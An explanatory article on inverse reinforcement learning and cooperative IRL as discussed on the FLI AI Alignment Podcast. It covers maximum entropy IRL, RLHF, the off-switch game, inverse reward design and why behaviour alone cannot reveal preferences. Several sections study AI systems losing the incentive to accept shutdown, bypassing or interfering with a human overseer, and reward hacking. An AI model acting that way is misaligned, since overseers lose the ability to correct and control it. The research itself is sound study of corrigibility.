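# Value Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning on the FLI AI Alignment Podcast, 2018 to 2019

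## The interviews and the method they discuss

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people want, instead of giving it a fixed objective. It is one branch of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The best-known value learning technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define IRL as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. A reward function scores states or actions, and so represents what an agent is trying to achieve. A policy determines what the agent does in each situation.

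Between April 2018 and October 2019, Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, discussed inverse reinforcement learning with four researchers over five episodes of the AI Alignment Podcast. Perry set up the series to cover alignment from many sides, with guests from ethics, governance and psychology as well as machine learning. Other episodes cover metaethics, moral uncertainty and cyber security.

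The series opened in April 2018 with the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, held that a machine should treat its objective as unknown and seek evidence about it from a person, though he thought most methods of doing this were still very far from practical. Rohin Shah, another Berkeley doctoral student, followed on 18 December 2018 in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). Shah had entered the field a little over a year earlier expecting to infer the correct utility function and optimise it. By the interview, he had dropped that plan and saw IRL as a tool for getting decent behaviour in the short term.

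Hadfield-Menell returned on 17 January 2019 in the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019). He presented cooperative IRL as a new definition of an effective AI system, in which the person and the machine are evaluated together. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) followed on 17 September. In it, Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences and that a machine should assemble them from the models in people's heads. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, appeared on 8 October in the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), which shares its title with his book. He wanted the whole field to stop building machines around fixed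 objectives, and he thought machines could learn human preferences from behaviour even though people are not perfectly rational.

Russell supervised both students, so four of the five conversations were with members of one research group. The doubts about IRL in these transcripts come mostly from people who were working on it.

### From rewards to behaviour

IRL reverses the ordinary problem of making decisions over time, which researchers usually describe with a Markov decision process. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes this process with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a table of probabilities for which state comes next when the agent takes a given action in a given state. It also includes a starting state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" here means that the next state depends only on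 the present state and action. The discount factor is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. At 0.99, the value Abbeel and Ng used in their experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Reinforcement learning takes all this as given and searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. A utility function is closely related to a reward function. It scores all outcomes on a single consistent scale, and an agent can maximise that score. Adding up the discounted rewards along one complete history of the world gives a utility for that history. Shah and Armstrong mostly say "utility function" when they mean everything a person cares about over the long run.

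Writing a reward function is harder than it sounds. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving on a highway. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and does not change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither believed he could specify the weights. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. A learner driver picks up the task by watching someone do it, without being given any weights.

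### Running the problem backwards

An IRL program starts from a record of behaviour. In the early papers, this was a set of demonstrations, made up of the states an expert passed through and the actions the expert took. The podcast guests counted a broader range of evidence. Hadfield-Menell treated comparisons between two alternatives, and even a reward function that a designer writes down, as data about what the designer wants. Russell included everything people have ever done, said, written or filmed.

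The program also needs a model of the environment, including what else the agent could have done. Perry suggested applying IRL to the Earth's whole ecosystem. Shah replied that if evolution could only choose among small mutations, IRL would probably infer that evolution was maximising reproductive fitness. But if evolution could have created any organism from scratch, the same history would look like a very poor attempt at maximising fitness, and it is unclear what IRL would infer.

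The last input is an assumption about how rational the agent is, because a choice is evidence of a preference only if the agent's preferences influence its choices.

Using these, the program searches through candidate reward functions. For each candidate, it solves the forward problem, working out how an agent with that reward would behave in this environment, and compares the result with the record. It then shifts towards the candidates that fit. The result is either one reward function or a probability distribution over many, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can turn either into a policy. The search takes a lot of computation because every step includes a full planning problem. Hadfield-Menell named the difficulty of the inference, especially at scale, as the main obstacle he faced in 2018.

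In the first Future of Life Institute interview, Perry proposed that IRL might be an empirical route to descriptive ethics, a way to find out what any agent values. Hadfield-Menell described it more modestly. He said that every learning method has a bias that controls how it generalises, and that IRL is behaviour modelling with a bias towards treating the agent as accomplishing a goal. This bias helps in new situations. Highway traffic is always different, so a program that copies a driver's movements is of no use there, but one that has worked out what the driver was trying to do can make a new plan. On this description, the modeller assumes that the agent has a goal, so IRL will return one for anything it is applied to.

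### From Ng and Russell to maximum entropy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms. They began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Jordan Alexander's explainer, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), sets out the condition. Label the action that the policy picks in each state as action 1. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

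(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ are the transition tables for the two actions. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy, so the condition requires that no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value.

The reward function R = 0 fits any observed behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Many less trivial reward functions also fit, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy and treated as the key issue. They preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by the widest margin, and they penalised large rewards so that most states score zero. This makes the problem easy to solve by linear programming, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the simplest reward function, which this method selects, is the true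 one.

Abbeel and Ng avoided the question by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "just hit another car" or "in the middle lane". The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature it accumulates. So if a learner's feature expectations are close to the expert's, its total reward is too, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the pool, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a manageable number of rounds, but said that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function.

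That hardly matters to someone who wants a car to drive acceptably, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what a person values. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* that Abbeel and Ng's learner will not surpass its expert, and that it can perform arbitrarily badly with the same reward in an environment that works differently.

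Later work addressed the fact that real people do not behave optimally. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) computes a probability distribution over reward functions instead of looking for a single answer. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) keeps the matching of features, but many different distributions over behaviour achieve the match. It uses the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the match requires. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(reward of the path), so equally good paths are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more likely.

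Ziebart and colleagues tested their IRL model on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, their model's most likely route shared, on average, 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best rival IRL model gave 77.7%. These gains in route prediction are real but small. Nobody had an independent record of what the drivers cared about to check the learned weights against.

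### Noisy rationality, with apples

The exponential rule is the usual form of noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random rather than systematic. Researchers can use the rule to infer what people value from their choices.

Suppose a person choosing from a bowl of apples and oranges prefers one fruit to the other, and the preferred fruit has a reward 1 higher. If choice probabilities are proportional to exp(reward), the person takes the preferred fruit with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and the other fruit about 27% of the time. An observer who starts at 50/50 and sees the person take an apple should therefore be about 73% confident that the person prefers apples. Each further apple multiplies the odds by e, so after five apples in a row the odds are about 148 to 1, or 99.3%. If the sixth choice is an orange, confidence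 falls to 98.2%. If the observer instead assumed perfect rationality, the first apple would make the preference certain, and the orange would be impossible.

These results depend on the favoured fruit being worth 1 more than the other. If it were worth 3 more, a single apple would take the observer to 95%, and if it were worth 0.1 more, to about 52%. The gap reflects both how much the person cares and how reliably they act on it, and the observer cannot separate the two from a single choice. The calculation also assumes that the person's mistakes are random. If a consistent bias made them choose the fruit they liked less, five apples would leave the observer 99.3% sure of the wrong answer, and more data would make the observer even surer of it. The impossibility proof that Armstrong co-wrote starts from this weakness.

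### What worked by 2019

IRL had done best in small or smooth environments such as gridworlds, road maps and simulated robots. Tucker and colleagues wrote in October 2018 that no IRL algorithm had reached human level on Atari video games, though ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which has access to the score, beat people on 70% of them. They concluded that the field had much more powerful tools for optimising known objectives than for learning them.

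Part of the difficulty is the size of the input. An Atari screen, after standard processing, has 28,224 dimensions, while a demanding simulated humanoid has 376. Tucker and colleagues started from the method of *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which one neural network generates behaviour and another, which contains the reward function, learns to distinguish that behaviour from the expert's. A minimal adaptation of this method never beat random play on Atari. With a larger training set for the second network and a compressed representation of the screen, they got close to expert level on Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks. On the racing game Enduro, the system scored a few points, while the expert scored over 400. It had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. The expert in both games was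 a trained program, so human error, the problem that most occupied the podcast guests, played no part in these results.

Comparisons were working better than demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The agent acted to maximise its current estimate of the reward while people compared clips of its behaviour and a neural network adjusted the estimate to fit their answers. The fit applied the exponential rule from the fruit bowl to the total reward of each clip. Under that rule, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. Human raters still make mistakes when the gap is large, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

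People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The agent learned most of the Atari and simulated robotics tasks that the team tried from between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach it a backflip, which has no obvious reward function. The rater only has to recognise a good backflip, not perform one. Because people keep comparing the agent's behaviour during training, they can mark it down when it exploits a flaw in the learned reward, which a fixed set of demonstrations does not allow.

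The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes this work as trying to learn a hidden human reward function, as IRL does, but from different data. Christiano and colleagues called their set-up an instance of cooperative IRL in which the person can only state preferences.

This branch of the research grew the most. In September 2019, a few weeks before Russell's interview, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the procedure to a language model, with people choosing the best of several passages of text. The procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became a standard stage in training chat assistants, including the first ChatGPT in 2022. Developers now combine it with training on judgments from AI models and on tasks, such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Those who still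 fit a reward to human comparisons commonly use the same exponential rule.

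## Hadfield-Menell's proposal: a machine that knows it does not know the objective

In the first Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell traced the trouble with badly specified objectives to what he called a bug in the theory of AI. A Markov decision process starts with a reward function that comes from outside the model. He thought this had been a fair assumption for making progress on optimisation, but that it had led the field to overlook the importance of getting the objective right. In the second interview, he explained why a mistake in the objective is worse than other mistakes. A robot with a wrong model of physics can correct it, because every action produces evidence about how the world works. The robot has no such evidence about what its task should have been, so the designer has to get the objective right.

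Hadfield-Menell expected designers to get the objective wrong because of Goodhart's law, an idea from social science. In his wording, once a metric becomes an objective, it ceases to be a good metric. Test scores are some evidence of intelligence until people start optimising for them. Anything a designer writes down will only correlate with what they want, and a strong optimiser will find the cases where the two differ. His example from 2018 was YouTube's recommendation system, which optimised for engagement and ended up favouring radical content because people being drawn into extremism are highly engaged.

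### One reward, two players

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the unknown objective into the mathematics. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot, defined by

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S, T and γ are the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and Θ is a set of possible reward parameters. The game begins with a starting state and one parameter, θ, drawn from the distribution P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players observe the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

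CIRL differs from ordinary IRL in how the robot uses the reward it infers. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer a desire for coffee, but it should not come to want coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, and learning about θ helps it do that.

The human is also a player and chooses what to show the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are very slightly better. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that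 interprets this correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. She teaches the robot without being told to, because its output counts towards her own reward.

IRL algorithms usually assume that the demonstrator is doing the task well, but the example shows that a sensible demonstrator will break that assumption. To measure how much this matters, the team simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid. A demonstrator steered for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone, using maximum entropy IRL to estimate the reward. One demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there. The other visited each area of high reward to convey the whole reward function. Across 500 random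 reward functions in each condition, the robot did significantly better on every measure after the instructive path. But both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one had an exact model of how the robot learned, which a real teacher would have to guess.

Two-player games with hidden information are usually extremely hard to solve. In a CIRL game only θ is hidden, which allowed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to prove that the game reduces to a single-agent decision problem in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its probability distribution over θ. This reduces the problem's complexity exponentially, though it can still be very hard to solve.

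### The off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, whatever the objective is, because it achieves nothing once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. This is a question about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to permit it or press the switch. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

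Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the human is perfectly rational, she permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The extra 4 is the expected loss she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot must treat the human's use of the switch as information about the action's value. If it models the human as a random event, like lightning, waiting has no advantage.

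If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting yields 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot then learns more and becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10*e*, so the threshold falls to 0.05. A robot supervised by someone who errs one time in ten should therefore wait in the first case and act in the second, even though the human is equally reliable in both. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

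In the first Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell concluded that a system learning about a person over time may start out open to oversight but later lose its incentive to accept it, as the theory predicts.

The paper itself uses noisy rationality, which is more forgiving than a fixed error rate. It also gives the robot a normal distribution over the action's value, with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

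Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of permitting the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² shrinks, so does the first term, and the incentive can turn negative. Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

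Designers cannot fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which a robot that is too unsure defers so often that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell's example was Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Word that kept offering help. It always went away when told to, but people found it annoying. He considered this a mild failure compared with a catastrophe, but one that hurts a product in the market, so companies have a reason to make their products less deferential.

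### Obedience when the model is wrong

The Off-Switch Game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that has to learn from a human's orders what she wants. In each round she orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. The researchers measured obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the advantage of autonomy as the extra reward it earns over a robot that always obeys.

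They proved that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the weights, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. The robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it eventually obeys only when the order is the best action available. The worse the human's decisions, the more the robot eventually gains over blind obedience, though it learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

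This changes when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that mattered, a robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the human gives an order because of something the robot cannot represent, the robot can only treat the order as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the full advantage in time. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

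They also found a way for a robot to notice that something is missing. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable, should almost always agree with the first order it receives. So it can obey for a trial period, ten orders in their test, and check how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to do as the human said. If that rate is noticeably below 100%, it should keep obeying. This worked in simulation, where the human really was noisily rational.

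Hadfield-Menell thought this result was a strong argument for corrigibility. People want an off switch because they will almost certainly fail to tell the robot about everything that matters, not because the ideal robot would need one.

### When the machine has private information

The guarantee in the Off-Switch Game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and found that a robot can have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

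In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. Only the assistant can tell which version the code suits, and only the human knows which version she is running. Matching code is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly, at −1, but new code on the old version crashes the computer, at −5. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. In this arrangement, which is the best possible, the human no longer decides whether to run old code.

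Garber and colleagues showed that the obvious remedies can backfire. They constructed a variant in which telling the human more about her own system makes the assistant ask less often, and other games in which letting the assistant send more messages has the same effect. The result is simple only at the extremes, where the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows.

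In these games the human is better off on average when the assistant bypasses her, but only if the assistant's model of the payoffs is right. Milli's simulations show what happens when it is wrong. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), which uses the later name for CIRL games, describes a related problem. Interference means choosing an action that leaves the human with a less informative view of the world than another action would. Garber and colleagues report that an assistant can have an incentive to interfere even when it shares the human's goals.

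One response is to stop relying on uncertainty for safety. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber's game. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this framework ranks the utilities in strict order of priority and does not need the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. It gives up the most attractive feature of Hadfield-Menell's proposal, which is that deference follows from the goal of helping. Designers must instead specify the safety utilities correctly.

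### A written reward as evidence

Most designers still write reward functions, and Hadfield-Menell wanted to make that practice safer as well. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. The evidence is good only for the environments the designer had in mind. If w* stands for the true reward weights, w̃ for the weights the designer wrote down and M̃ for the training environment, they assume that

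P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)]).

Here φ(ξ) counts the features of a path ξ, and the average runs over the paths a robot would take in M̃ if it optimised w̃. The formula assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour in the training environment that scores well under the true reward. β measures how good the designer is at writing such functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

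The paper's example is a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only those kinds of terrain, but the real world also contains lava. Her reward function gives lava some arbitrary value, and a robot that takes it literally may drive into the lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps, so her reward function is no evidence of how she wants the robot to treat it. The inference therefore leaves the robot unsure about lava, although it is sure about grass.

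A robot that is uncertain about its reward function can still drive into lava, because if it maximises expected reward, it behaves exactly as if the average reward function were the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample many plausible reward functions and plan for the worst of them at each step. On test maps that were 5% lava, it drove into the lava less often than a robot that took its reward function literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. In a test of reward hacking, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, and the robot headed for a target that both detected. The gains were smaller when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

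A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The authors thought the robot should go back and ask the designer. They had not tried the method with real designers, whose mistakes may be systematic.

### The person and the machine as one system

By January 2019 Hadfield-Menell had long struggled to explain what CIRL was for. In the second Future of Life Institute interview, he contrasted it with the idea of rationality that the field had borrowed from economics, in which a rational agent is one that pursues its own goals well. CIRL evaluates the human and the robot together, by how well the pair serves the human. A solution therefore combines a teaching strategy with a learning strategy, and neither can be evaluated without the other. He pointed out that engineers already work this way. They write an objective, watch what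 the system does, rewrite the objective and run the system again, but their theory covers only the last run.

He also used CIRL as a frame for comparing other proposals. In debate, the human's strategy is to judge and the machine's is to argue. He thought Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of services, with no single powerful agent, would fit as well. Embedded agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, was the hardest to place. He admitted to being biased in favour of his own research area. Describing a proposal in this way requires specifying what the human is expected to do, but the frame is too broad to show which proposal is best.

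He acknowledged that the model assumes one human and one robot, a fully observed world, and preferences that never change. He did not believe people's preferences are fixed, and he called preferences "ultimately a fiction of some kind", useful for talking about ourselves and one another. He had started work on people who discover what they like through experience, which he considered a richer problem than CIRL.

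Hadfield-Menell also could not define alignment for a system that makes mistakes. In the 2018 interview he described a chess assistant whose suggestions are bad 90% of the time. Most people say it is not aligned with the player. He then explains that it searches for a win, using the correct definition of winning, and always finds any win within ten steps, but usually runs out of computing power before it reaches one. People who hear this explanation first almost always call the assistant aligned but stupid. He thought it was probably not aligned if somebody hostile had chosen the rule of thumb it uses to compare unfinished positions, but he was unsure about the case where the rule just happened to be bad. In 2019 he added a version in which all the program's moves are computed in advance and stored in a table, leaving no search to inspect. Perry suggested measuring alignment by how far a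 system achieves what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell replied that this sounded like asking whether the system's policy was optimal, which is an older and different question.

### More than one person

When a system has both a designer and a user, someone has to decide how much control each one has. A system can be too responsive to the wrong people. Hadfield-Menell mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the messages people sent it, and that users of the forum 4chan deliberately radicalised.

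Hadfield-Menell was wary of choosing any rule for combining people's values, because whoever picks the rule imposes their own morals through it. Perry objected that somebody has to decide. Hadfield-Menell answered that no single agent had decided how human societies combine values, and that the process had grown out of argument and coordination. If forced to choose, he would devote equal optimisation effort to each individual and let something like a parliament or a court work out the rest, perhaps with artificial agents arguing on each person's behalf. This leaves more open than a formula would, but it is still a contestable rule, because it settles in advance who counts as an individual and gives each of them an equal share.

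He preferred to think of alignment as learning norms. People behave differently at work, at home and around children, and he regarded learning these differences as a basic part of intelligence. He wanted machines to learn norms too, much as children absorb morals from their parents, and to match human morality before anyone tried to surpass it. He cared most about the mundane rules that nearly everyone accepts. He thought a robot living with an isolated tribe should probably respect its customs, but he did not know where to draw the line if a custom was abhorrent.

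### Scaling up

In 2018 Hadfield-Menell saw two ways to build such systems. A program that explicitly tracks its beliefs about a person's preferences allows proofs but is very hard to build. A program that merely has an incentive to form such beliefs is easier to scale, but being confident that it is aligned is much harder. For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer.

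In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses those estimates to plan.

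With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved the person around four actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant removed a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game. They proposed training language models in the same way. For example, a coding assistant's goal could be a set of tests that the user cannot fully see, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding a bug.

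The assistant also needs a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two assumed that people play close to optimally, with one allowing for roughly the random errors of noisy rationality. Both predicted real players' actions poorly and built houses much faster than people do. Models that imitated recordings of five players predicted far better but built too slowly. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning towards the goal. The researchers could compare the models because they had given each player the blueprint and so knew what every player was trying to build.

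## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Someone watching ordinary behaviour has no blueprint like the one Laidlaw's team gave its players, and has to work out both what a person wants and how well they pursue it.

### What a rational agent leaves open

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour fits many reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the harmless part of this ambiguity from the part that matters. If one reward function gives four states the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, an agent will behave identically under both in every environment. The second is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. Amin and Singh call this harmless ambiguity representational unidentifiability and compare it to counting in dollars or cents.

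Experimental unidentifiability arises because the observer has seen too few situations. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at square *y* and pass through *y* whenever that adds no steps. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, which also shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

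Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design any environment can find an optimal agent's rewards to any precision, up to rescaling, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to identify the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

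All of this assumes that the agent chooses optimally. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Shah gave an example without that assumption, in which he is offered an apple or an orange and takes the apple. He may like apples and be good at getting what he likes, or he may like oranges and have a systematic bias that makes him always choose the opposite of what he wants. Offering him more fruit in more environments does not show which is true, because if he has the bias, he would choose wrongly there too.

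### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this problem as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add no information.

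By their Theorem 1, for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. The theorem has a second half, which is just as short: any planner that can produce π for some reward function is compatible with π too. Armstrong summarised both halves for the Future of Life Institute by saying that preferences cannot be inferred without assumptions about rationality, or rationality without assumptions about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, and they connect the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In terms of probability,

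P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

so an observer who has no view about which planners are likely cannot calculate how well any reward function explains the behaviour.

A planner that ignores its input may look like a trick, but Armstrong and Mindermann's Lemma 6 gives three simple pairs that fit any policy. Applied to someone who takes the apple, they are:

| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for orange | Explanation of the choice |
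|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | He wants nothing and takes apples anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | He wants to do anything except what he does |

The same method works for a person's whole life. The greedy pair assigns a reward of 1 to every action the person takes, including mistakes and actions they later regret, and 0 to every other action.

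A machine designed to help people cannot rule out high regret by choosing a policy that compromises between possible reward functions. Regret is the difference between the best result available under the true reward function and the result the machine achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. The largest possible regret is the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward function where that gap is widest. The machine's regrets under that function and its negative add up to the gap, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

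If each fruit is worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from fetching a fruit worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A machine that always fetches apples could have a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin never has an expected regret above 1, which is the best the bound allows, even without observing the person. The bound describes only the worst case, because calculating how badly a machine would do on average would require the missing probabilities.

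### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual way to choose between them is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy π, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each pair in the table needs only a program for π and a few extra lines, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be.

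Another problem is that negating both parts of any planner-reward pair (p, R) gives a pair, (−p, −R), that produces the same behaviour. The planner −p reverses the sign of its reward function before using it, so the two minus signs cancel. The negated pair takes a barely longer program to write, so "dislikes apples and always chooses badly" is about as simple an explanation as "likes apples and chooses well".

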